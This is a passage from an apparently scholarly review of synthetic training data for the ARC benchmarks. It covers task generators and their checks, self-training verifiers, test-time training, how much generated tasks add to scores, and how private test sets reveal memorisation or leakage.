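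The size of such a dataset is a poor guide to how many different rules a solver would learn from it. For another model in the same project, Ouellette generated about 5 million training samples from only three task generators. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of more than 2.3 million tasks based on symmetries, paths through the grid and cellular automata (grids in which each cell changes according to its neighbours).

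Nguyen and Trinh directly measured duplication among generated rules. Their rules are short programs in a small, purpose-built language. For example, one rule takes the three topmost objects, aligns their upper-right corners, and keeps only the cells that all three cover. They generated 89,600 candidate rules, all with different code, and ran each on a fixed set of probe grids to compare what they did.

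| Result | Candidate rules |
|---|---|
| Same behaviour as another rule | 5,705 |
| Same behaviour after a rotation or reflection | 29,423 |
| Nearly the same behaviour | 413 |
| Ran on too few of the probe grids | 16,957 |
| Accepted | 37,102 |

The first two rows make up 39% of the candidates. The proportion would differ for other generators, but comparing the text of programs or descriptions would miss duplicates like these.

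Next, Nguyen and Trinh checked for ambiguity. Each task has five demonstrations and one test pair. They compared the intended rule with up to eight similar rules and with every version of its program that had one part changed. They kept the task only if each of these alternatives got at least two of the six pairs wrong, so the five demonstrations exclude every one of these alternatives, whichever pair serves as the test. Nguyen and Trinh also rejected any task that one of 12 simple shortcuts could solve, such as copying the output of a demonstration. These shortcuts had solved 15.7% of the tasks from one of their earlier generators. Of the 18,635 accepted rules they tried to turn into tasks, 29% never yielded a valid one.

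The finished collection has 12,000 rules and 95,993 tasks, and took about 56 hours to build on ordinary processors. The generator's checks are the strictest described here, but they exclude only the alternatives on a finite list. Nobody has tested whether people can solve the tasks.

The tasks also don't look much like ARC. Every input has exactly six colours, with a colour key along its border. The output is never larger than the input, and it has the same shape as the input in 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. Training on these tasks did not improve Nguyen and Trinh's results on hidden ARC tasks. The mismatch is a plausible reason, and if so, checking individual tasks carefully does not make up for how much they differ from the test.

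Overlap with the test is also hard to rule out, because a developer who finds no copied grids may still have trained on the test's rules. An audit compared the original 12,000 tasks with 19,721 published ones and found no matching task, pair or input, even after allowing for rotations and recolouring. But it compared grids, so it could have missed shared rules. Nguyen and Trinh had held back 600 rules for testing, and 457 of these turned up in another training set they derived from the collection, although none of the pairs did.

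The table summarises the generators and their main checks.

| Generator | Source of the rules | Size | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-ARC | 400 public puzzles | At least 10,000 examples per rule | A second program computes the same output |
| ARC-GEN | The same 400 puzzles | As many examples as needed | The generator can reproduce every original example |
| BARC | Language model, from at most 160 seeds | 400,000 tasks | The code runs |
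| GIFARC | Language model, from animations | 10,000 tasks | The code runs |
| NVARC | Language model, in several stages | About 103,000 puzzles | The code runs |
| Nguyen and Trinh | Search through a small programming language | 12,000 rules, 95,993 tasks | Rules behave differently, and similar rules fail on the task |

### Training on a model's own solutions

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which the same model writes tasks, solves them, and trains on its own successful reasoning. Suppose a model writes 10,000 puzzles as programs, so that the correct outputs are known. The model then attempts each puzzle 16 times, given only the demonstrations and the test input, and writes out its reasoning. A verifier compares each final grid with the correct one. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to a match, and the improved model starts the next round with harder puzzles.

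The verifier has to be very reliable because the loop trains the model on whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If the model gets 300 out of 1,000 attempts right, the verifier accepts those and 35 wrong ones, so about 10% of the new training data is wrong. On harder puzzles, from which the model has the most to learn, it might get only 20 out of 1,000 right. The verifier then accepts those and 49 wrong ones, so 71% of the data is wrong.

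ARC suits this method because a program can compare two grids exactly and random guesses are rarely correct. Even a three-by-three grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways. With four-option multiple-choice questions, about a quarter of random guesses would be correct, and the model would train on the reasoning that came before those guesses.

Nguyen and Trinh did the filtering part of one such round, using real puzzles with known answers. They had Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, attempt the puzzles, then trained it on 1,036 of its solutions that ended in the correct grid, leaving out those in which it reasoned in circles or gave up. NVIDIA has published a dataset for this general kind of training, *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1*. It contains ARC-style puzzles for a model to solve by writing a program for each, along with the expected output so that a computer can grade the attempt.

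Without a stored answer, a verifier can only test whether a proposed program reproduces the demonstrations, which is a weaker check. Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the programs that fitted all the demonstrations still gave the wrong answer on the test input. In about half of these cases, most of the other programs that fitted the demonstrations gave the right answer, so a majority vote would have corrected the error.

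If a puzzle's demonstrations fit two rules equally well, the stored answer follows only one of them, and the verifier rejects sound reasoning that leads to the other. The developer has to check the tasks as well as the answers. The range of training tasks could also become narrow, since the model trains only on puzzles that it can both write and sometimes solve.

Developers can also generate tasks from failed attempts to solve a puzzle. Trelis explains a technique called hindsight relabelling in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*. A program that gives the wrong outputs for one puzzle is still a correct solution to some other puzzle, so the developer pairs the original inputs with the program's outputs and treats the result as a new task. The answers are correct by construction, but the rule came from a mistake and may be one that no puzzle designer would choose.

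### Practice made from the test task itself

A model can also train during the test, on data made from the demonstrations. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this. Suppose a task has three demonstrations, A, B and C. One practice task hides the output of C, and the model has to predict it from A and B. Two more practice tasks do the same for A and for B.

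Holding out each of a task's three demonstrations in turn gives three practice tasks, or six if the program also swaps the order of the two remaining demonstrations. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each, or 48 in total. Swapping colours multiplies the number again, since ten colours can be rearranged in more than 3.6 million ways. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 practice examples per task. The NVARC system uses 128 copies of each task, made by combining eight rotations and reflections with 16 recolourings.

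Rotation is safer here than it would have been for RE-ARC. When the program rotates all the pairs in a task the same way, "blocks fall to the bottom" becomes "blocks rise to the top" in every pair, so the task remains consistent.

The model trains briefly on this data by adjusting a small set of added weights, then answers the real test input. By default, Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate set of these weights for each task. They also had the model answer several rotated or reflected versions of the test input, reversed the rotation or reflection in each answer, and took a vote among the results.

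Transformed copies of a puzzle's demonstrations contain no new evidence about its hidden rule. If two rules fit all the original demonstrations, both will also fit the copies once the rules are transformed in the same way. The developer adds the knowledge that ARC puzzles usually still make sense after such changes.

Unlike the other methods in this section, test-time training gets its examples from demonstrations that the benchmark already counts. But developers combine it with earlier training, so the resulting score reflects both. Akyürek and colleagues first trained their model on synthetic ARC-like tasks and found that its abilities before the test strongly affected the final result.

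### Generated games

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and in the later ones the player has to combine what it learned earlier.

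To make a lookalike game, a developer has to generate a program that updates the screen after every action, a winning condition, and winnable levels. The generators behind CoinRun and Procgen produce new levels of known games, much as RE-ARC produces new examples of known rules. For new games, a developer could adapt BARC's approach and have a language model combine the mechanics of existing ones. Because the game program would report whether the player had won, it could also serve as the verifier in a self-feeding loop. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* lists training on many generated lookalike games as a form of overfitting that the official leaderboard should discount as far as possible.

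The Foundation's designers built their own games by hand but used automatic checks that would also work on generated games. One program plays at random for up to a million steps to find crashes and levels a player could win by luck. Another maps the states a player can reach and estimates the chance that random moves will win. The designers allowed at most one win in 10,000 random attempts, except on tutorial levels, which could be easier.

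The designers also tested for duplicated games by asking whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If each separate solution took 100 lines and a joint solution took 90, the games would probably be too similar.

These checks can't show whether a person could work out the goal. To test that, the Foundation had ten people try each game and required at least two to finish it. Without human testing, a generator could easily produce winnable games whose goal nobody could reasonably guess. Practice on such games might teach a model to try everything, which would be a poor strategy on ARC-AGI-3 because the score depends on using few actions.

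### Using one generator for both training and testing

Anyone can use a published generator to produce both new test examples and unlimited training data by running the same program with different random seeds. Whether this is a problem depends on what the test is meant to measure.

Moffitt used ARC-GEN for the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship, in which contestants wrote the shortest programs they could to solve the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. If he had checked programs against only the original examples, a contestant could have stored the answers in the program. He therefore generated 100,000 examples, hundreds for each puzzle, and required every program to solve all the examples for its puzzle. Contestants could generate more examples themselves, but this did no harm because the contest tested whether a program followed a known rule.

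Chollet's objection to CoinRun would also apply to a few-shot benchmark whose tasks came from a published generator. If the organisers generated 100 new tasks on the day of the test, nobody could have seen them, but a developer could have trained a solver on a million others from the same program. Those training tasks would match the test distribution exactly, which no imitation of ARC is guaranteed to do.

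Keeping the generator secret would help, but developers can try to reconstruct it from published examples. Hodel reconstructed a generator for each of ARC's 400 training puzzles, usually from only a few examples. Reconstructing the source of the rules is harder, because the public puzzles are only a sample of what ARC's designers might think of. BARC and NVARC are attempts to do this, but their developers cannot directly measure how close they came without access to the hidden tasks.

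Published generators are more useful for measuring learning when the researcher also controls the training. Hodel suggested training a separate model for each task on a fixed number of examples, then testing it on new examples of the same task. RE-ARC's generators also have a difficulty setting, so a researcher could train on small grids with few objects and test on larger, more crowded ones. If the models start from scratch, the researcher knows how many examples each one has seen.

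## What generated tasks add to scores

The cleanest way to measure what generated tasks add is to train two copies of one model, one with the tasks and one without, and keep everything else the same. Competition teams rarely do this, because they change whatever might raise their score. Nguyen and Trinh note that the highest-scoring ARC systems of 2024 and 2025 trained on generated tasks, but they also trained during the test and searched through many candidate answers. A few published experiments at least partly separate the effects of these methods.

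### Better puzzles in the same quantity

In one of the clearest comparisons, Li and colleagues trained the BARC project's two models, one that writes programs and one that predicts grids, on the same generated puzzles. Both started from Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters.

They then compared two sets of puzzles. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, wrote the code for both sets and the puzzle descriptions for the first. The stronger GPT-4 wrote the descriptions for the second. The table gives the percentage of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 that the models solved in two attempts.

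| Model | Descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | Descriptions by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes programs | 11.07 | 18.78 |
| Predicts grids | 13.50 | 15.25 |
| Both combined | 19.50 | 26.50 |

Both columns use the same base model and the same amount of search, so the gain most likely comes from the puzzles, which Li and colleagues describe as richer and more diverse. The combined system solved 28 more tasks out of 400. The grid-predicting model solved only seven more, which could easily be chance.

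The comparison shows that the quality of generated puzzles matters as well as their number, but not how the models would have done without any.

The bottom row also includes a gain from combining the two models, which needed no additional puzzles. The combined system uses the program writer's answer if one of its programs fits all the demonstrations, and otherwise uses the grid predictor's. With the better puzzles, this added almost 8 percentage points to the program writer's score, about as much as the better descriptions had added. The two models mostly solved different tasks, even though they were trained on the same puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's competition, describes the same pattern among entrants. The best systems that used only one of the two approaches scored around 40%, and all the top scores came from combining them.

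Test-time training made an even larger difference. Li and colleagues report that it raised the grid predictor's score from 19.25% to 29.75% in later runs with more generated data.

### What the winning system of 2025 owed to test-time methods

NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the fully private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues list the next two teams at 16.53% and 12.64%. They write that NVARC's entry made heavy use of synthetic data and extended the 2024 winner, a test-time training system by a team called the ARChitects.

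The generated puzzles may not account for all of NVARC's 7.5-point lead over the runner-up, the ARChitects' own new entry. The ARChitects had switched to a different kind of network that year, and NVARC had also added an improved version of a second, much smaller model. NVIDIA credits the win to synthetic data, test-time training and "disciplined engineering", without saying how much each added to the score.

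Nguyen and Trinh later came closer to separating how much each part of the method contributes to the score. They ran NVARC's released grid model on the 120 semi-private tasks, and it averaged 28.96% over four runs. They report that about 90% of the puzzles in the model's training data were synthetic. When they turned off test-time training and the search for likely answers, sampled answers from the unchanged model and had a larger model choose two of them, the score fell to 10.42%. This was a single run, and the method of choosing answers also changed, but the drop of more than 18 points is far larger than the usual variation between runs.

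So the practised model could do relatively little until it also trained on the demonstrations of each test task. Practice may still have added more than 10 points, because its effect may depend on test-time training. Suppose a model scores 2% with neither, 10% with practice alone, 5% with test-time training alone and 29% with both. Practice then adds 8 points without test-time training and 24 points with it. Nguyen and Trinh measured the equivalents of the 10% and the 29%. Measuring the other two would require training NVARC's model again without the generated puzzles.

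Changes to the harness can also raise a score as much as most changes in training. ARC Prize (2025) tested a harness from the company Poetiq that has a model repeatedly check and revise its solutions. The harness raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% without any change to the model, though the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

A system can also reach a modest score without training. Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a solver with no neural network, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for short programs that explain the demonstrations, guided by pattern detectors that its developers chose. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. This is close to the score of the third-placed team in 2025, although that team was tested on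 hidden tasks. AlexNot's developers did build in their own knowledge of what ARC puzzles are like, much as Evans did with ANALOGY.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. Nguyen and Trinh found that NVARC's released model averaged 2.6 points less, so the two kinds of solver may complement each other. But identical runs in their experiments typically differed by about 2 points, so one result is weak evidence of a 2.6-point gain.

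### When more generated tasks did not help

Nguyen and Trinh also tested whether further training could improve NVARC's model. They compared training on real ARC tasks with training on several kinds of generated ones, including the 95,993 tasks from their collection of 12,000 rules. The real tasks were all public and came from both versions of the benchmark. The table gives scores on the 120 semi-private tasks.

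| Further training of NVARC's model | Runs | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 28.96 |
| Real tasks only | 22 | 31.72 |
| Real tasks, then a mixture with 25% generated tasks | 1 | 29.31 |
| Real tasks and all 95,993 generated tasks | 1 | 28.61 |
| A mixture with 86% generated tasks | 1 | 28.47 |
| Real tasks and 5,580 generated tasks | 1 | 28.06 |
| 1,090 real tasks and 36,000 generated tasks | 2 | 26.88 |

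Training on real tasks added almost 3 points, and there were enough runs that the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. These runs had only 1,920 task records to train on, and many were duplicates, leaving just 1,147 different tasks. Every model that also trained on generated tasks scored lower than the average for models trained on real tasks alone.

Most of these models had only one run. The model trained on all 95,993 generated tasks scored 3.1 points below the real-task average. That gap is about 1.6 times the typical variation between identical runs, so it could be due to chance. It is less likely that five different mixtures all scored low by chance. The training runs also differed in length and settings, so the table can't show that the generated tasks did harm, but it does suggest that they didn't help.

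The most likely reason is that these generated tasks look very different from ARC's own, while the real tasks included the public evaluation set, which closely resembles the hidden sets.

NVARC's model had already trained on about 100,000 puzzles, most of them synthetic, so Nguyen and Trinh measured only what a second, less similar set of tasks adds. These results therefore do not show that generated tasks are useless for ARC. Li and colleagues started from a general language model, which had much more to learn about grid puzzles. Both findings could be right if NVARC's model had already gained most of the benefit of generated puzzles from the first 100,000.

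Nguyen and Trinh also ran about 25 shorter experiments with different task mixtures and training methods, using between 1,000 and 97,113 training tasks. They tested the resulting models without test-time training on 15 public evaluation tasks, which had 18 test inputs in total. Each model solved between one and three inputs. The original model solved two, or three when it trained on each task during the test.

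A test with only 18 inputs can show very little. One more correct answer raises the score by 5.6 percentage points. With two correct answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 35%. If training on generated tasks had doubled a model's true success rate from 11% to 22%, the model would still have solved three inputs or fewer about 41% of the time. The test would therefore often have missed a very large improvement. The one additional input solved with test-time training is also weak evidence that this training helps.

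Before each run on the 120 hidden tasks, Nguyen and Trinh checked the system on four tasks. Over 49 runs, the correlation between the score on this check and the hidden score was only 0.14. Even a single run on the hidden tasks is therefore much better evidence than the short experiments.

### From 24% to 91% in a year

In December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the fully private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%.

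Generated puzzles probably don't explain most of this increase. NVARC published its puzzles and code in 2025, so every team in 2026 could start from them. In the experiments described above, systems built on NVARC's model scored between about 25% and 35% in most configurations. Teams scored much higher with newer general-purpose models that reason at length before they answer.

Nguyen and Trinh's own results show the difference, because they tried three open models on the same hardware. Each system had 12 hours on four modest graphics processors to solve the hidden tasks. NVARC's model averaged 33.06% with better scheduling and further training on real tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, the reasoning model they trained on its own correct solutions, reached 44.03%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger model from the same family, reached 56.67% with a tool for checking programs.

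Even Qwen3.8-27B's improvement owed little to its training. Its score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, but Nguyen and Trinh attribute most of the rise to how they ran the model. For example, they gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any a second, and had the model write a program after each answer and test it on the demonstrations. ARC Prize had measured 42.36% for the original model without a time limit. Much of the gain therefore came from losing less performance to the twelve-hour limit.

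Frieder's system, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. That is about 30 points above Nguyen and Trinh's best result with the same model, hardware and time limit. Several copies of the model work on each puzzle independently, writing and testing programs in their own workspaces, and a further step inspects the solutions and revises the answers. Frieder also compressed the model so that many copies could run at once, and modified the software that serves it to save memory and avoid repeating work.

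Some of Frieder's gains may come from practice. The system records its own attempts in a form suitable for further training. In each track, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, one of Frieder's selected submissions used weights trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. If those attempts were on ARC-style puzzles, that training was also practice for the test. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices in design, inference and training.

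After the 2025 competition, ARC Prize judged that engineering had become the main obstacle to a high score on this kind of puzzle. The 2026 results fit that judgement well.

But the developer of a general-purpose base model may have trained it on ARC puzzles or on generated ones. When a team replaces an old base model with a new one, part of the gain could therefore come from lookalike tasks that the team has never seen. Comparing finished systems can't separate this from an improvement in general reasoning.

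### Whether the gain carries over to other tasks

If practice on generated puzzles makes a model better at learning new rules, the model should also improve on tasks that the generator could not have produced. Nguyen and Trinh checked this in the run with 36,000 generated tasks, which came from 72 short programs designed to cover every grid size from 1×1 to 30×30. Before and after this training, they tested NVARC's model on new tasks from the same programs and on real ARC tasks.

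| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same 72 programs | 14 of 240 | 148 of 240 |
| Inputs from 30 real evaluation tasks | 9 of 47 | 8 of 47 |

The score on the generator's own tasks rose from about 6% to 62%, while the score on real tasks hardly changed. With only 47 real inputs, the test could have missed a gain of a few points, but it clearly rules out a gain as large as the one on the generator's tasks, which would have meant about 35 correct answers. There was no large gain on the hidden tasks either. The trained model scored 27.22% on them at an intermediate stage and 26.53% at the end, slightly below the original model.

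A few-shot benchmark made from those 72 programs would have shown a tenfold improvement. Its test tasks would have been new, each with only a few demonstrations, so anyone who saw only that benchmark could have concluded that the model had become a much faster learner.

Transfer was also poor in the opposite direction. Nguyen and Trinh gave NVARC's model 30 tasks from their collection of rules, without further training on such tasks. It solved two without test-time training and six with it. Versions of Qwen3.8-27B that they had trained for ARC solved between one and five of the 30, although the same models solved about 30% of the public ARC evaluation inputs in a single attempt. Although both kinds of task use coloured grids and hidden rules, skill at one did not guarantee skill at the other. But the generated tasks may simply be harder. They are about twice as long as real ones when written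 out for the model, and nobody knows how well people would do on them.

How developers train a model on generated tasks may matter as much as the tasks themselves. In another experiment, Nguyen and Trinh trained Qwen3.8-27B on 37,201 examples, 36,000 of them from generated tasks. They trained it to give the answer grid without reasoning first. It scored 2.08% on the semi-private tasks, about the same as the 1.5% that ARC Prize had measured for the original model with reasoning switched off. They concluded that the training examples had to include the reasoning.

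Reinforcement learning leaves the model free to reason, because it rewards only the final answer. Stojanovski and colleagues (2025) built *Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 puzzle generators with verifiers, for this kind of training. They found that small language models trained on some categories of puzzle also improved in certain other categories and on established mathematics problems. This is better evidence of a general gain than a higher score on the practised puzzles. It does not establish whether the models learned new rules faster, since many of these tests involve applying known methods and include no demonstrations of an unfamiliar rule.

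Lake and Baroni (2023) studied the learning of new rules more directly in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a transformer on many generated episodes, each with its own small invented language. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green circle and "dax fep" three red circles. The network receives a few such phrases with their meanings and must infer that "wif fep" means three green circles. The meanings change from episode to episode, so memorizing them doesn't help.

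After this practice, the network combined new words about as well as people did and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. Earlier networks had often failed such tests of compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Lake and Baroni presented the result as an answer to the long-standing argument by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that neural networks lack this ability.

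One can object that the network had practised exactly what the test measured. Its training and test episodes came from the same kind of generator, so the result shows that a network can acquire the skill from the right practice, but not that it would develop the skill from ordinary experience. The natural reply is that people have practised too. Adults who take such a test have spent decades combining words in new ways, and it would be odd to deny that they have the ability just because they learned it.

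Both points seem right, but they concern different questions. Lake and Baroni asked whether a standard network can have the skill at all, and the practice does not matter for that question. It matters a great deal to anyone using the score to compare how efficiently two systems learn. The network's failures also show the limits of the practice. The network did very well on new combinations of the kinds it had practised, but failed when a test required longer outputs or new kinds of sentence structure.

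### Telling a general gain from a gain in the format

A model can score higher on a practised format without getting better at learning rules. Nguyen and Trinh found that Qwen3.8-27B sometimes produced its end-of-turn marker in the middle of its reasoning, typically while listing the rows of a grid, which left the answer empty. On a small set of ten tasks, preventing this raised the number of correct inputs from five to eight out of 13, although the model had become no better at finding rules. Training on thousands of grid puzzles could correct many smaller faults of this kind, such as miscounting rows, and each correction would look like faster learning in the score.

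A researcher could test whether practice has done more than that by presenting the same kind of rule in another form. A rule about objects on a grid might become a rule about beads on a string or items in a list. Suppose practice on grids raises a model's score on grid puzzles from 20% to 60%. If its score on equally difficult bead puzzles rises from 20% to 55%, most of the gain is general. If that score rises only to 23%, nearly all of the gain is specific to grids.

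Longer training may improve a model's reasoning whatever the material, so the researcher also needs a second model that starts from the same base and gets the same amount of training on something unrelated to the benchmark, such as programming problems. If the second model improves on the bead puzzles as much as the first, the researcher can't attribute the first model's improvement to the grid puzzles in particular.

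Varying the number of demonstrations would also help. A model's score with three demonstrations can rise because it makes fewer errors when drawing the output, even if it needs as many demonstrations as before to identify the rule. But if the practised model scores as well on the bead puzzles with three demonstrations as the unpractised model does with six, and both make equally few errors when told the rule, then practice has helped the model learn new rules from fewer demonstrations. The same improvement on grid puzzles would be much weaker evidence of this, because the model might simply recognise rules it had practised.

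## What a private test set catches and what it misses

Benchmark organisers can rarely run controlled experiments like these, because they don't train the models they test. Instead, they compare a model's score on public tasks with its score on hidden ones. A model that memorised the public answers should do worse on hidden tasks of the same difficulty. But a model that practised on a million lookalike tasks should do about equally well on both, because the hidden tasks are as familiar to it as the public ones.

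The table shows the pattern of scores that each cause would produce on its own, assuming that the three ARC sets are equally difficult and that people find the out-of-distribution tasks no harder.

| Cause of the high score | Public | Semi-private | Fully private | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised public tasks | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Leaked semi-private tasks | Low | High | Low | Low |
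| Practice on lookalike tasks | High | High | High | Low |
| General ability to learn rules | High | High | High | High |

Several causes can raise a model's scores at once. Suppose a model would score 40% on each of the three ARC sets through general ability alone. Lookalike practice adds 20 points on all three, memorised tasks add 15 on the public set, and tasks that leaked through an API add 5 on the semi-private set. The model then scores 75% on the public set, 65% on the semi-private set and 60% on the fully private set. An organiser can work out the effects of memorisation and leakage by comparing these scores, but can't distinguish the 20 points from lookalike practice from general ability. Those points disappear only on out-of-distribution tasks, where the model scores 40%.

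### A new version of an old arithmetic test

GSM8K is a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style and kept them private. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* compares models' scores on this new set, GSM1k, with their scores on GSM8K.

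The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. Several families of models, including Phi and Mistral, did better on GSM8K in almost every version and size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The overfitted models could still solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model, dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k.

A drop in scores means little if the new problems are harder, so Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In another check, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 GSM1k problems. This second check is weak because individual results varied by about one problem, so with 14 people it could easily have missed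 a 10% difference in difficulty.

The differences between models are more convincing. If GSM1k were harder than GSM8K, all the models should have scored lower on it, but the leading ones did not. Neither did GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two older models that Zhang and colleagues used as controls because GSM8K could not have contaminated them.

*Excess Separability* (2026) lists other possible explanations for the gap. The matching may be imperfect, GSM1k may be harder in some unmeasured way, or models may have adapted to superficial conventions in GSM8K. The paper proposes checking whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart from superficial features alone, and if it does no better than chance, the matching worked.

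Memorisation seems to explain only part of the drops. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. One of the most overfitted models, a version of Mistral called Math-Shepherd, was relatively unlikely to reproduce it. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that graded steps of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this process passed on information about GSM8K's solutions, even if Math-Shepherd never saw the problems. They also suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release.

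If they are right, practice on lookalike tasks can by itself cause a drop from public to hidden scores when the lookalikes resemble the public items more closely than the hidden ones. The same could happen on ARC if a developer built a generator around the public evaluation puzzles. The equal scores predicted in the table hold only for practice that covers the whole task distribution evenly.

Searching the training data for copied test items doesn't detect generated questions that merely resemble them. *TinyGSM* (2023) generated 11 million unique questions in the style of GSM8K and used them to train small language models, which scored above 80% on the test. It searched the questions for any run of 13 words that also appeared in the test set, ignoring numbers and punctuation, and found only 22 questions with a match. A developer could delete those 22 and keep nearly all the practice questions.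 GSM1k would probably not reveal this training either if the generated questions resembled both test sets equally.

### When the hidden tasks are harder

People can also score differently on two sets without having trained on either. On ARC-AGI-1, crowd workers averaged 76% on the public training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. ARC's designers intended the training tasks to be easier. If a model had the same scores, someone who didn't know this might have blamed the 12-point gap on memorisation.

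ARC-AGI-1's evaluation sets also differed in difficulty, but by accident. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that the public set was generally easier than the private one. Chollet explained in 2024 that the private tasks came last and were more varied, and that nobody had calibrated the sets against each other.

In mid-2024, the leading competition system, allowed three guesses per task, scored 54% on the public evaluation tasks and 37% on the fully private ones. The 17-point gap could have come from overfitting, harder private tasks or both, but it is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

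Around the same time, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a large number of candidate programs for each puzzle, and reached 50% on public tasks. Other systems had scored higher on the public set, but Greenblatt's took first place on the new leaderboard when ARC Prize introduced its semi-private set. Harder tasks would lower every system's score but not necessarily change the ranking, so the most likely explanation is that the other systems had overfitted the public tasks more. The result also eased the concern that GPT-4o had seen the public puzzles in training. The comparison was incomplete, however, because the strongest competition system had no published score on the new set.

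Chollet and colleagues used human testers to calibrate the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets. They recruited 407 people, paid them a fee plus $5 for each task solved, and recorded 13,405 attempts at candidate test inputs. They then calculated the share of people who fully solved each task and divided the tasks among the public, semi-private and fully private sets so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between sets.

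The true difference between two sets could be three or four points even if their measured averages are within a point of each other. About nine people tried each task, so the average for a set of 120 tasks comes from roughly 1,080 attempts. With a success rate of 75%, each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

Tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. The designers favored newly written tasks for the private sets, while tasks that were already public stayed public. If the new tasks differ in style, for example by combining more steps, they might be harder for models even if they aren't harder for people.

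Careful calibration also lets developers use the public set to check whether training on tasks from a particular generator is likely to raise the score on the hidden set. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the opposite choice, a public set that deliberately leaves out some of what the hidden games contain.

### How large a gap has to be

A model's scores on perfectly matched sets will still differ by chance because each set is a small sample of possible tasks. If a model's true accuracy is p and a set has n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 120 tasks and an accuracy of 50%, that is √(0.25/120), or about 4.6 percentage points.

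The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 6.5 points. The gap must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 13 points, to be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

| Tasks in each set | Standard error of one score (points) | Gap needed at the 95% level (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 13.9 |
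| 120 | 4.6 | 12.7 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 1,200 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 2,100 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

With 1,205 problems, GSM1k could reveal an 8-point drop that an ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set would be too small to detect. If memorisation raised a model's public ARC-AGI-2 score by 5 points, the gap between its public and private scores would be statistically significant at the 95% level only about 12% of the time.

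The figures are for a model with 50% accuracy, where chance variation is greatest. At 90% accuracy, a gap of about 8 points between two sets of 120 tasks is enough to be unlikely by chance. Partial credit also reduces chance variation slightly. Nguyen and Trinh note that the 120 public evaluation tasks have 172 test inputs, and a solver that gets one of a task's two inputs right earns half credit.

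Testing more models does not fully solve the problem, because they are all tested on the same tasks. If the semi-private set happens to contain several puzzles that are unusually hard for current models, all their scores will be lower.

The published gaps on ARC-AGI-2 are mostly too small to interpret. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% in ARC Prize's official test on the semi-private ones. At these accuracies, the gap would have to be about 11 points to be clear. In the official test, Land could also use only services that would not store the tasks, and reports that this restriction lowered accuracy.

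Poetiq, whose harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score, found that many language models did significantly worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The article gives no figures. Poetiq expected its own system's score to drop on ARC-AGI-1 too, but thought that ARC-AGI-2's better-calibrated sets might reduce the problem.

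Poetiq announced a score above 60% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and ARC Prize later verified a score of 54% for the version built on Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq's announcement covered systems that used several models, so the two scores may come from different versions. Even if the version is the same, a gap of around 6 points could easily be chance.

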